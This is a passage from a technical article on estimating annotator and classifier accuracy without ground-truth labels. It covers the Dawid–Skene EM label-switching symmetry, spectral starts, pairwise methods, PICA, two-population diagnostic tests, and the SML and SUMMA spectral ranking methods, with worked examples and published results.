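The first step can overrule a majority of annotators. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), which uses the model to decide which sense of a word a sentence contains, gives an example in which class 1 makes up 20% of the items and class 2 the other 80%. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2. The first annotator answers 1 on 75% of class-1 items but also on 40% of class-2 items, and the second does so on 65% and 30%. The third, who is more reliable, answers 2 on only 10% of class-1 items and on 80% of class-2 items. Multiplying each class's share by the probabilities of the three answers gives $0.2\times0.75\times0.65\times0.1=0.00975$ for class 1 and $0.8\times0.4\times0.3\times0.8=0.0768$ for class 2, so the item has only an 11% chance of belonging to class 1.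 Exchanging the two shares and the two rows of each annotator's matrix changes this to 89% with the same votes.

Dawid and Skene call EM slow but sure, although it guarantees only a local maximum. In their own data, patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three of 4, yet the maximum likelihood fit put the patient in class 4 with a probability of 1.00. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (*Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, 2004) refitted the model with several priors and got probabilities between 0.60 and 0.98 for class 3. With 63 unknowns and so few ratings, I would not trust either result very far, but a probability of 1.00 is plainly too high.

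### How the first guess decides the names

EM preserves the symmetry between labelings. Suppose two runs begin from opposite guesses, so that an item with a 0.9 chance of being positive in one run has a 0.1 chance in the other. Step 2 gives the second run the first run's confusion matrices with their rows exchanged, and a prevalence of $1-p$ instead of $p$. Step 1 then produces opposite class probabilities again, so the two runs remain opposite and have the same likelihood in every round.

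The table shows two such runs for the three labelers from the first section, with a prevalence of 30%, sensitivities of 0.9, specificities of 0.8 and unlimited items. One run starts from the majority vote and the other from its reverse. Each cell lists prevalence, sensitivity and specificity.

| | Started from the majority vote | Started from its reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After round 1 | 36.4%, 0.872, 0.855 | 63.6%, 0.145, 0.128 |
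| After round 2 | 34.9%, 0.859, 0.831 | 65.1%, 0.169, 0.141 |
| After round 3 | 34.0%, 0.862, 0.823 | 66.0%, 0.177, 0.138 |
| In the limit | 30%, 0.9, 0.8 | 70%, 0.2, 0.1 |

If EM starts with a guess of 50% for every item, which stays the same when the classes are swapped, it never leaves that guess. Step 2 counts every item equally toward both classes, so each labeler gets the same yes rate on positives as on negatives, which is 41% in the example. The votes then carry no information about the class, so step 1 returns 50% for every item again. A small change to these guesses that favors one orientation is enough for EM to escape. Near this point in the example, the gap between a labeler's yes rates on the two classes grows by about 85% per round. The gap grows in the direction of the initial change, so a random change produces a random orientation.

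A common way to avoid label switching is to start EM from the majority vote. This is sensible, but it ties the class labels to the majority's usage, a choice that appears in neither the likelihood nor the list of assumptions. EM can still depart from the majority vote on individual items, but it will usually keep the majority's version of which class is which, because it climbs to the nearer of two equally high peaks in the likelihood.

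Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analyzed three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Each radiologist had looked for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Walter and Irwig took their starting values from the majority opinion, which gave a prevalence of 4.5%, and after three iterations they arrived at 5.4%. They estimated that the first radiologist had a false-positive rate of 1.1% and missed 23.5% of the true cases. In the mirror solution, 94.6% of the men have the condition and this radiologist detects it in 1.1% of them. Walter and Irwig don't mention this implausible solution. They write that with three or more observers all the parameters can be estimated "without constraints". This is true as a count of unknowns, but they also needed suitable starting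 values to reach the plausible solution rather than its mirror.

Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial, but report no evidence of adversarial labeling in their datasets. Estimates that start from the majority vote could not reveal an adversarial majority, because they would assign high accuracy to those annotators.

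Bayesian versions also need an anchor to fix which class is which. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) fitted the Dawid–Skene model and five others with priors chosen to avoid favoring any class. They ran four chains from widely spread starting points and required $\hat R$ below 1.1. Such priors don't determine which class gets which name. If each of four chains settled at random on one of two labelings, all four would match only one time in eight, so agreement about the annotators' accuracies would have to come from the starting points or from luck.

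### A start computed from moments

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, replaced the majority vote with a starting point for which they could prove that EM succeeds. They write confusion matrices with a column for each true class, so what this section has called a row is a column in their algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Divide the workers into three groups and average the votes within each group. Every item then has three lists of $K$ numbers, one per group, giving the share of the group that chose each answer.
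2. Multiply entries from two groups' lists and average the products over all items to get the second moments. Products of entries from all three lists give the third moments.
3. Transform the lists of two groups so that they have the same expected values, class by class, as those of the remaining group. The moments then take the form
$$M_2=\sum_k p_k\,\mu_k\otimes\mu_k,\qquad M_3=\sum_k p_k\,\mu_k\otimes\mu_k\otimes\mu_k,$$
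where $\mu_k$ is the column of that group's average confusion matrix for class $k$, and $\otimes$ means the table of all products of entries.
4. Recover the columns $\mu_k$ and the shares $p_k$ from these two tables, and decide which column belongs to which class. Repeat for the other two groups.
5. Use the group matrices to work out each individual worker's matrix, from how often the worker's answers coincide with those of another group.
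6. Run EM from there for at least one round.

The second moments alone do not determine the columns, for the same reason that two labelers were too few in the first section. The values $p=0.5$, $s=0.731$ and $t=0.911$ produce the same $M_2$ as the true values, but different third moments. The computation first uses $M_2$ to turn the unknown columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1. It then finds these vectors one at a time by repeated multiplication with the transformed $M_3$, much like finding the eigenvectors of a matrix. Statisticians call this a tensor decomposition.

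Both formulas are sums over classes, so the algorithm returns the columns in arbitrary order. Zhang and colleagues name each column by its largest entry. If the workers in a group answered "spaniel" more often than anything else on one kind of item, the algorithm names that kind "spaniel". The names are correct if, in each group, the average probability of the right answer exceeds that of any single wrong answer. The smallest such gap is called $\kappa$. Because the condition applies to group averages, step 5 will still properly estimate the matrices of individual workers who are wrong more often than right.

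Two columns may have their largest entry at the same class. Suppose a group answers yes on 90% of positives and on 60% of negatives. The columns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and "yes" is the largest entry in both. The algorithm then picks one of the two at random for the class "yes". Neither column has its largest entry at "no", so the algorithm picks either column at random for that class. The resulting order is right a quarter of the time and reversed a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the algorithm uses one column twice, which produces a matrix with no inverse, and step 5 needs the inverse. The algorithm also chooses separately for each group, so the groups may end up with different orders. None of this contradicts the theorem, because $\kappa$ is negative here, but the workers' answers are still informative, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Assigning the columns one to one,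 as the relabeling methods for mixture models do, would prevent duplicates and, in this case, also name the classes correctly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of EM after this start labels every item correctly with high probability, provided that the conditions hold and there are enough workers and items. The required number of items may be very large, because it grows with the fifth power of the number of classes and the inverse thirteenth power of a quantity that measures how clearly the groups' votes distinguish the classes. For three groups that vote like the labelers in the running example, the second factor alone exceeds a billion. Zhang and colleagues think these constants can be improved, and the experiments better indicate how the method performs on ordinary datasets. The table gives the percentage of items each method got wrong.

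| Dataset | Classes | Items | Workers | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from moments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 2 | 108 | 39 | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Textual entailment | 2 | 800 | 164 | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Document quality (TREC) | 2 | 19,033 | 762 | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 807 | 52 | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Web search results | 5 | 2,665 | 177 | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

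EM improves on the majority vote in every case, by as much as 14 percentage points, but it makes little difference whether EM starts from the majority vote or from moments. The same was true in simulations with 100 workers and 1,000 two-class items. When each worker labeled about a fifth of the items, the majority vote mislabeled 18.85% of items, EM started from the majority vote 7.65%, and EM started from moments 7.64%. EM converged faster when started from moments. Zhang and colleagues drew each worker's sensitivity and specificity at random between 0.3 and 0.9, so the average worker was better than chance. Both starting methods rely on this assumption, and the comparison does not test what happens when it is false.

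In the simpler case where a worker has the same accuracy whatever the true class, the algorithm includes an explicit step that assumes workers do at least as well as chance on average. It first estimates each worker's accuracy from pairwise agreement. If the average estimate is below $1/K$, the accuracy of random guessing among $K$ classes, it replaces each estimate $\hat p$ with $2/K-\hat p$. With two classes, estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

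Theorists have since moved to more flexible models. *Recovering Labels from Crowdsourced Data* (Pilliat, 2025) shows that, for one such model, estimating workers' abilities is no harder without the true labels than with them in the main range of cases. Without true labels, a result like this needs something else to fix the orientation first, because votes cannot fix it.

### Using only pairs of annotators

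Estimating third moments requires many items that three annotators, or three groups of annotators, have all labeled, and crowdsourced data are often too sparse for that. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) showed that tables of how pairs of annotators labeled the same items can be enough if some annotators are very good at recognizing particular classes.

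Suppose labeler B never answers yes on a negative item. Every item that B calls positive is then truly positive, so labeler A's yes rate on those items is A's sensitivity. Similarly, if labeler C never answers no on a positive item, A's no rate on the items that C calls negative is A's specificity.

For each answer that another annotator can give, the general method takes the items that received it and lists how often annotator A gave each possible answer on them. Each list is a weighted average of the columns of A's confusion matrix, because the items come from a mix of true classes. If the other annotator is a perfect specialist, who gives that answer only to items of one class, the list equals that class's column. The specialists' lists are therefore the corners of the convex hull of all the lists. MultiSPA finds these corners by treating the lists as vectors, picking the longest, removing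 its direction from the others, and repeating until it has picked $K$ of them.

Without specialists, the estimates are biased. In the running example, 34% of the items that one labeler calls positive are negative, and another labeler answers yes on only 66% of the items the first calls positive, far below the true sensitivity of 0.9. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the error stays small if the specialists are nearly perfect. They also propose a slower method, MultiSPA-KL, which fits all the pairwise tables together. With three or more classes, this method doesn't need perfect specialists if the annotators' strengths differ enough from class to class. With two classes, its condition amounts to requiring perfect specialists.

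MultiSPA treats each annotator separately, so each matrix may come back with its columns in a different order. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two remedies. The first uses annotator A's matrix and the table of A's and B's joint answers to calculate what B's matrix should look like in A's order, then matches the matrix found for B to this result. This makes the orders consistent, but all the matrices may still share the same wrong order. The second rearranges the columns of each matrix so that its largest entries lie on the diagonal, which "makes a lot of sense" if one believes that all the annotators are reasonably trained. Under that assumption, it makes the orders consistent and also identifies which class each column represents.

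The pairwise methods did best where data were scarce. In one test, ten machine classifiers sorted nursery-school applications into four classes, and each labeled a random half of the items. MultiSPA-KL was wrong on 4.3% of the items, EM initialized with MultiSPA on 4.4%, and the majority vote on 4.8%. EM was wrong on 37.2% when it used Zhang and colleagues' initialization and on 66.5% when initialized with the majority vote.

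An error rate of 66.5% after a start that was 95% correct is probably not due to swapped labels. In simulations with three equally common classes and sparse answers, EM from the majority vote was wrong on 66.9% of the items. When the classes made up 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 of the items, it was wrong on 83.1%. Putting every item into a single class, one of the rare ones in the second case, would give almost exactly the same error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues note that sparse data can leave many zeros in the estimated matrices. A zero rules out a class whenever the labeler gives the corresponding answer, and if the zeros rule out every class for an item, step 1 of EM has to divide zero by zero. In their experiments on crowdsourced data, both groups of researchers replace very small entries with a small positive number, such as $10^{-6}$. The methods' error rates were much closer on those data. For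 the web search results, MultiSPA-KL was wrong on 14.6%, EM from the majority vote on 16.0% and EM from moments on 16.9%.

### Annotators who name the classes differently

Besides the ambiguity in the class names shared by all labelers, an individual labeler can mix up the names. Swartz and colleagues consider an assessor who confuses two categories so badly that each diagnosis is more often wrong than right. If a comparison with an expensive definitive test reveals this, they recommend exchanging the assessor's two diagnoses throughout the data instead of discarding them. When the rows of a confusion matrix are the true classes, this exchange swaps two columns of that assessor's matrix, whereas label switching swaps the rows of every assessor's matrix.

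*Permutation-Invariant Consensus over Crowdsourced Labels* (Giancola, Paffenroth and Whitehill, 2018) addresses the case in which each annotator may use different names for the same classes, and nobody knows how the names correspond. People who sort photographs of faces might group them well but confuse the words "amusement" and "satisfaction". People who divide a picture into regions may color the regions however they like. A longer student report with the same title (Giancola, 2018) gives an example with ten points in three clusters, where two annotators mostly agree and the third writes 3, 1 and 2 where the others write 1, 2 and 3. The majority vote gets eight of the points right, and the method, PICA, gets all ten.

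PICA gives each annotator a "style matrix" of how often the annotator writes each name for each true class. This is a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix with the added constraint that every column, like every row, must sum to 1. With three classes, the constraint reduces the free parameters per annotator from six to four. With two classes, it forces sensitivity and specificity to be equal, which would misdescribe the labelers in the running example. Simple counting in step 2 of EM no longer gives valid matrices, so PICA adjusts them gradually, rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both sum to 1.

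Giancola compared PICA with three alternatives, including a model with ordinary confusion matrices, like Dawid and Skene's, and a heuristic that picks one annotator as leader, translates everyone else's class names into the leader's and takes a vote. In the first two tests, people recruited online sorted six short texts into three groups, and Giancola expected them to sort by language. The third test was a simulation in which each of 100 annotators had a random set of class names and one of the three classes made up only 5% of the items. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

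| Method | Texts, three annotators | Texts, two answers from each of 25 annotators | Simulation with a rare class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 89 | 92 | 47 |
| Translation into a leader's names | 90.5 | 59 | 62 |
| Ordinary confusion matrices | 96 | 97 | 79 |
| PICA | 93 | 94 | 88 |

The ordinary matrices did better on the real data. PICA's constraint helped when one class was rare, because the other rows determine the row for that class and it doesn't have to be estimated from a few items.

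Private names are recoverable because they affect agreement. For example, one annotator's 3 may keep coinciding with everyone else's 1. Renaming the true classes for all annotators at once does not affect agreement, so PICA's final names are arbitrary, and Giancola scored each method under whichever naming gave the highest accuracy. That is fair for colored regions, which have no correct names, but for amusement and satisfaction it measures only whether the faces are in the right groups. For cases in which most annotators probably use the standard names, Giancola offers an optional penalty that pulls every style matrix toward those names. The majority vote serves the same purpose in ordinary EM.

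### Two tests in two populations

Medical researchers often have only two labelers, such as two diagnostic tests. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980) introduced the remedy mentioned in the first section, applying both tests in two populations with different prevalences. Walter and Irwig give the example of the Mantoux and tine tests, two skin tests for tuberculosis. Later researchers also used the method on animals, as in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*.

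Hui and Walter estimate the two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities by maximum likelihood. Walter and Irwig state that the design requires no constraints, because the data have six free frequencies for these six unknowns. However, two solutions fit the data equally well.

Suppose both tests have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the prevalence is 30% in population A and 60% in population B. Each test is then positive in 41% of A and 62% of B, and both are positive together in 27.1% of A and 50.2% of B. Prevalences of 70% and 40%, with sensitivities of 0.2 and specificities of 0.1, give exactly the same percentages. The difference between the two positive rates shows why. It equals

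$$(p_B-p_A)(s+t-1),$$

which is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ in the first solution and $(-0.3)\times(-0.7)=0.21$ in the second. The data show that the product is positive but not whether both factors are.

The usual remedy is to require that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1, or equivalently that balanced accuracy exceed 0.5. Swartz and colleagues trace this restriction to a 1996 paper that some of them wrote with Michael Evans and Irwin Guttman, and they consider it nonsensical model building to use a prior that leaves the symmetry in place. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* warns that a Bayesian analysis without a restriction or an informative prior can also switch labels mid-run.

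An analyst needs to assume that a test is better than guessing for only one of the tests. If errors are independent, two tests agree more often than chance within a population when both are better than guessing or both are worse, and less often when one is better and the other worse. So once the analyst assumes the first test is better than guessing, the data show whether the second is too.

In the mirror solution, population A has the higher prevalence instead of population B. An epidemiologist who knows which population has more disease can therefore choose between the solutions without knowing how well either test works.

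## Ranking classifiers from their covariances

When two classifiers make independent errors and are both better than guessing, they agree more often than chance would predict, and the excess grows with their accuracy. With three or more classifiers, these excesses are enough to rank them by accuracy without an answer key, apart from one undetermined sign. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) developed the method for yes-or-no classifiers in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*.

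### Why accurate classifiers vary together

Let $f_i$ be classifier $i$'s answer, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let $Y$ be the item's true class, coded the same way. The class imbalance $b$ is the average of $Y$, so $b=0.6$ if 80% of the items are positive. Let $\pi_i$ be the classifier's balanced accuracy. The rescaled accuracy $a_i=2\pi_i-1$ is 1 for a classifier that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong.

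A classifier with sensitivity $s_i$ and specificity $t_i$ gives an average answer of $2s_i-1$ on positive items and $1-2t_i$ on negative ones. These averages differ by $2a_i$, so the average answer for an item of class $Y$ is $(s_i-t_i)+a_iY$. If errors are independent, $Y$ is the only thing that makes two classifiers' answers vary together. Their covariance, the average product of the two answers' deviations from their means, is therefore $a_ia_j$ times the variance of $Y$, which is $1-b^2$:

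$$q_{ij}=(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2)\qquad (i\neq j).$$

Suppose $b=0.6$ and that three classifiers have balanced accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so that $a=(0.6,0.4,0.2)$. The covariance is $0.6\times0.4\times0.64=0.1536$ for the first two classifiers, 0.0768 for the first and third, and 0.0512 for the second and third.

Each covariance is a product of one number per classifier, $q_{ij}=v_iv_j$, where $v_i=a_i\sqrt{1-b^2}$. A matrix whose entries all have this form has *rank one*, and $v$ is its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, apart from scaling. With three classifiers, simple arithmetic recovers it:

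$$v_1^2=\frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}}=\frac{0.1536\times0.0768}{0.0512}=0.2304.$$

So $v_1$ is 0.48 or −0.48. Dividing the first two covariances by $v_1$ gives the other two entries, so $v=\pm(0.48, 0.32, 0.16)$. If the sign is positive, the first classifier is the best and the third is the worst. But the covariances do not determine how good each classifier is. If the classes were equally common, this $v$ would mean balanced accuracies of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58.

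The diagonal of the covariance matrix contains each classifier's own variance instead of the $v_i^2$ of the rank-one matrix. If the three classifiers are equally accurate on positives and negatives, their variances are 0.870, 0.942 and 0.986, while the corresponding $v_i^2$ are 0.230, 0.102 and 0.026. The leading eigenvector of the uncorrected matrix is proportional to (1, 1.14, 0.99), so it would rank the second classifier first. Parisi and colleagues therefore replace the diagonal before computing the eigenvector. They estimate each $\log|v_i|$ by least squares from all the pairs, using $\log|q_{ij}|=\log|v_i|+\log|v_j|$, and fill in the diagonal from these estimates. The diagonal matters less with many classifiers, and in their simulations skipping the correction made the ranking only slightly worse.

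Sampling error is a greater concern with few classifiers. With 600 items, the covariance of 0.0512 has a standard error of about 0.039, so the estimated order of these three could easily be wrong. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 37,000 items. Adding classifiers also helps, because each new one has a covariance with every other classifier.

### A weighted vote

The same vector can also combine the classifiers' answers. If someone knew each classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the maximum likelihood choice for an item would be the class that makes the observed answers more probable. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities turns this choice into a weighted vote,

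$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i f_i\log\alpha_i+\log\beta_i\Big),\quad \alpha_i=\frac{s_it_i}{(1-s_i)(1-t_i)},\quad \beta_i=\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{t_i(1-t_i)}.$$

For classifiers close to guessing, with $s_i$ and $t_i$ near 0.5, $\log\alpha_i$ is approximately $4a_i$ and $\log\beta_i$ is approximately zero. The factor of 4 is the same for every classifier and does not affect the outcome. Since $v_i$ is proportional to $a_i$, the rule simplifies to

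$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_if_i\Big).$$

Parisi and colleagues call this the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML). It requires neither the class imbalance nor any individual sensitivity or specificity.

Both the SML labels and the ranking depend on the sign of $v$. Suppose the first two classifiers in the example answer yes and the third answers no. With the positive sign, the sum is $0.48+0.32-0.16=0.64$, so SML labels the item positive. The negative sign changes this sum to $-0.64$ and flips the other sums too, so all the labels are reversed. Sorting the entries of $-v$ also reverses the ranking, putting the third classifier first and the first one last. If the classifiers are equally accurate on both classes and a coin toss breaks ties, SML has a balanced accuracy of 79.4% with the correct sign and 20.6% with the wrong one. Parisi and colleagues choose the sign by assuming, for example,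 that most classifiers are better than random.

A weighted vote can be accurate even when a simple majority vote is not. Suppose two classifiers are right 55% of the time on each class and a third is right only 5% of the time. The majority vote is right on 33% of the items. SML gives the third classifier a weight nine times as large as each of the others' and of opposite sign, so its output is always the reverse of that classifier's and is right on 95%. However, the assumption that most of the classifiers are better than chance depends here on two that barely are. If sampling error changed the signs of both their covariances with the third, SML would always match the third classifier's output and be right on 5%.

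The approximation gives too little weight to a classifier that is much better than the rest. In the example with balanced accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the SML weights are in the ratio 3:2:1, so the second and third classifiers together can tie with the first. With the exact weights, 2.77, 1.69 and 0.81, the first classifier outweighs the other two combined, which raises the balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 80%. Jaffe and colleagues' i-SML method estimates each sensitivity and specificity separately and uses the exact weights. They compared the methods on 19,000 recordings from a gamma-ray telescope, with ten classifiers, each trained on 200 examples. i-SML was more accurate than SML in all 30 runs, by about two percentage points on average, and both did much better than the majority vote.

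### The third moment and the commoner class

To estimate sensitivities and specificities, i-SML needs the class imbalance, which the covariances leave undetermined. Jaffe and colleagues obtain it from triples of classifiers. The third moment $T_{ijk}$ is the average product of three classifiers' deviations from their mean answers. Within a class, classifier $i$'s deviation averages $a_i(Y-b)$. If the three classifiers' errors are independent, the third moment is therefore $a_ia_ja_k$ times the average of $(Y-b)^3$:

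$$T_{ijk}=-2b(1-b^2)\,a_ia_ja_k.$$

In the example, this is $-2\times0.6\times0.64\times0.048=-0.036864$. A Weizmann Institute page that accompanies the code for these methods omits the factor of 2. Estimating the imbalance with that version would give 0.83 instead of 0.6.

Dividing the third moment by $v_1v_2v_3$ removes the unknown accuracies and leaves a number that depends only on the imbalance:

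$$\alpha=\frac{T_{123}}{v_1v_2v_3}=\frac{-2b}{\sqrt{1-b^2}},\qquad b=\frac{-\alpha}{\sqrt{4+\alpha^2}}.$$

With $v=(0.48,0.32,0.16)$, the ratio is −1.5 and $b$ is 0.6. With $v=(-0.48,-0.32,-0.16)$, the ratio is 1.5 and $b$ is −0.6. Either way, dividing $v$ by $\sqrt{1-b^2}=0.8$ gives the rescaled accuracies, so the analyst has two complete solutions.

| | Original solution | Mirror solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
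| Class imbalance $b$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Balanced accuracies | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Covariances | 0.1536, 0.0768, 0.0512 | 0.1536, 0.0768, 0.0512 |
| Third moment | −0.036864 | −0.036864 |
| Vector $v$ from the covariances | 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 | −0.48, −0.32, −0.16 |
| Vector $w$ from the third moments | −0.549, −0.366, −0.183 | −0.549, −0.366, −0.183 |

The last row explains a remark by Jaffe and colleagues that seems to contradict the rest. They write the third moments as $T_{ijk}=w_iw_jw_k$ and correctly point out that $w$, unlike $v$, has no sign ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every entry reverses a product of three entries and leaves a product of two unchanged. But $w$ equals the rescaled accuracies multiplied by the cube root of $-2b(1-b^2)$, which changes sign with $b$. The data determine that the first entry of $w$ is −0.549, which means that the first classifier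 is better than chance if positives are more common and worse than chance if negatives are.

Anyone who knows which class is more common can therefore use the third moment to resolve the sign ambiguity, without knowing the exact prevalence or assuming anything about the classifiers' quality. A doctor who is sure that fewer than half of the patients have a disease can reject the solution in which most of them do. The share must be below half in the dataset itself, which may differ from the population if researchers deliberately included extra people with the disease.

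If the classes are equally common, the third moment is zero in both solutions, so knowing the prevalence doesn't help to choose between them. The scale of the accuracies is still recoverable, because $b=0$ implies $\sqrt{1-b^2}=1$, but the accuracies could be either $\pi_i$ for every classifier or $1-\pi_i$ for every classifier. A small imbalance barely helps. For these three classifiers with $b=0.1$, it would take about 44,000 items to reduce the standard error of the third moment to half the moment's size. For given accuracies, the third moment is largest when about 79% of the items belong to one class, and it shrinks as the other class becomes rarer.

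Jaffe and colleagues choose the sign of $v$ by assuming that most classifiers are better than random. They give formulas for calculating sensitivity and specificity when the prevalence, and therefore $b$, is known, as it might be to an epidemiologist, but they don't use it to choose the sign. Doing so can make the assumption unnecessary. If the three classifiers are equally accurate on both classes, combining $b=0.6$ with the wrong sign gives the first one a specificity of −0.16, which is impossible. With weaker classifiers, both signs may give possible values, but the wrong one still predicts a third moment of the opposite sign.

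Another method by Jaffe and colleagues uses the complete patterns of answers. For each candidate value of $b$, it calculates the sensitivities and specificities that fit the means and covariances, then picks the $b$ under which the observed patterns are most probable. In simulations with ten classifiers, the method was more accurate than using third moments. It has the same symmetry, because reversing both $v$ and the candidate $b$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

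For more than two classes, Jaffe and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question about each class, such as "cat or not a cat?", and apply the two-class method to each. This yields the share of each class and how often each classifier recognizes it, but they prove that the covariances from these two-way splits can't generally determine the rest of the confusion matrices. Each question also has its own sign ambiguity to resolve. The method also needs the classifiers' errors to be independent of one another among all items that are not cats, which doesn't follow from independence among dogs and among cars separately. If classifiers mistake dogs for cats more often than they mistake cars for cats, their false "cat" answers will tend to coincide on the dogs.

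### Simulated classifiers and real ones

Parisi and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated classifiers with independent errors, each answering the same 600 questions. Half of the correct answers were yes. The balanced accuracies were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so about 40% of the classifiers were worse than guessing. In at least 80% of the runs, the most accurate classifier had the eigenvector entry with the largest absolute value, and in more than 99% it was among the top five. SML was considerably more accurate than majority voting. Starting EM from SML's labels improved them only slightly.

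Ranking by absolute value avoids the sign problem, but it measures only how informative a classifier is, not whether its predictions are reversed. Classifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.7 and 0.3 have entries of the same size. The method found the best classifier in these simulations because the accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, which put the best classifier farther from chance than the worst. If they had ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, the largest entry would usually have belonged to the worst classifier. The third moment could not have distinguished these cases, because the two classes were equally common.

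Choosing the sign that makes most entries positive would usually have been correct. But each simulated classifier had a 60% chance of being better than random, so in about 2% of ensembles a majority would be worse than random. In those ensembles, this rule would reverse the whole ranking, even with unlimited data.

The tests on real data used 33 standard machine-learning algorithms and 17 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and ecology. Each algorithm trained on its own random 90% of the same training examples in the smaller datasets, while the training sets did not overlap in the larger ones. The table shows six of the datasets, and its middle columns give the share of the matrix's total variation that each of the two largest eigenvalues accounts for. These shares would be 100% and 0% for an exact rank-one matrix. The last column gives the median true rank, over many runs, of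 the algorithm that the method placed first.

| What the algorithms had to predict | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | True rank of the inferred best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a breast tumor is malignant | 92.8% | 1.4% | 2 |
| Whether listeners tagged a song as a favorite | 78.1% | 5.4% | 3 |
| Whether a US area lies in the north, from census data | 70.0% | 9.0% | 1 |
| Whether a place name begins with a vowel, from its other letters | 57.9% | 23.1% | 2 |
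| Whether a NASDAQ stock opens above its last closing price | 50.4% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Whether an abalone is male or female | 37.4% | 12.8% | 8 |

The inferred best algorithm had a median true rank of 1 on three of the 17 datasets and was in the top three on 13. The abalone data gave the worst result. This is a good record for a method that used no correct labels, but the algorithms it ranked had trained on correctly labeled examples of the same task, which made a reversed majority unlikely.

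A covariance matrix can be nearly rank-one even when the classifiers' errors are dependent. In the song data, many classifiers made identical errors, yet the first eigenvalue accounted for 78.1% of the total. That share was higher than in the census data, where Parisi and colleagues judged that independence approximately held. In every dataset, EM's median balanced accuracy was at least as high when it started from SML's labels as when it started from the majority vote. The difference was clearest where many classifiers were close to guessing, as in the place-name data and two of the stock-market datasets, where starting from the majority vote sometimes led to very poor results.

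### Classifiers that rank items

Many classifiers produce a confidence score, which SML reduces to a yes or no. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Classification Predictions* (Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky, 2019) extends SML to use the order of the scores. In the extended method, SUMMA, each classifier ranks the $N$ items from 1, the most likely to be positive, to $N$, the least likely. Classifier $i$'s performance $\Delta_i$ is the average rank of the negative items minus the average rank of the positive ones.

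Suppose a classifier ranks five items and the two positives come first and third. The positives' average rank is 2 and the negatives' is 3.67, so the difference, $\Delta_i$, is 1.67. Dividing by $N$ and adding one half gives 0.83. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive ahead of a random negative. Here it does so for five of the six pairs. Reversing the order would give a $\Delta_i$ of −1.67 and an AUC of 0.17.

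If classifiers' rankings are independent within each class, the covariance of two rankings has the same form as before, with the prevalence $p$ in place of the imbalance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j)=p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

The third moment is $p(1-p)(1-2p)\Delta_i\Delta_j\Delta_k$. Ahsen and colleagues give a formula for moments of every order and note that none of them changes when $p$ becomes $1-p$ and every $\Delta_i$ becomes $-\Delta_i$.

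The method estimates the $\Delta_i$ up to scale from the eigenvector of the covariances, as SML does, and at least three classifiers must be informative. It then labels an item positive if the classifiers, weighted by their eigenvector entries, rank it above the middle of the list. Estimating the AUCs themselves also requires the prevalence. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky, 2018), derives a quadratic equation for the prevalence by comparing the sizes of the second and third moments. The equation resembles Corrada-Emmanuel's for three classifiers. If 80% of the items are positive, it is $p^2-p+0.16=0$, with roots 0.8 and 0.2.

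Ahsen and colleagues point out that a classifier with a strongly negative $\Delta_i$ has usually learned something real but follows the opposite labeling convention, for example because someone reversed the class codes. In the 2018 version, they choose the sign that makes the most entries positive, assuming that most classifiers use the right convention. In the published version, they assume that all classifiers use the same convention.

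With 30 simulated classifiers whose AUCs ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, SUMMA's combined ranking had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for a simple average of the ranks. The correlation between the estimated and true AUCs was above 0.75 on all six real datasets. Choosing the wrong sign would have made these correlations negative, so they depend on the majority convention as well as on the covariances. The combined ranking beat every individual classifier on three of the datasets and came second on two. On the sixth, a breast cancer dataset, it came eighth, but nearly all the classifiers performed almost perfectly.

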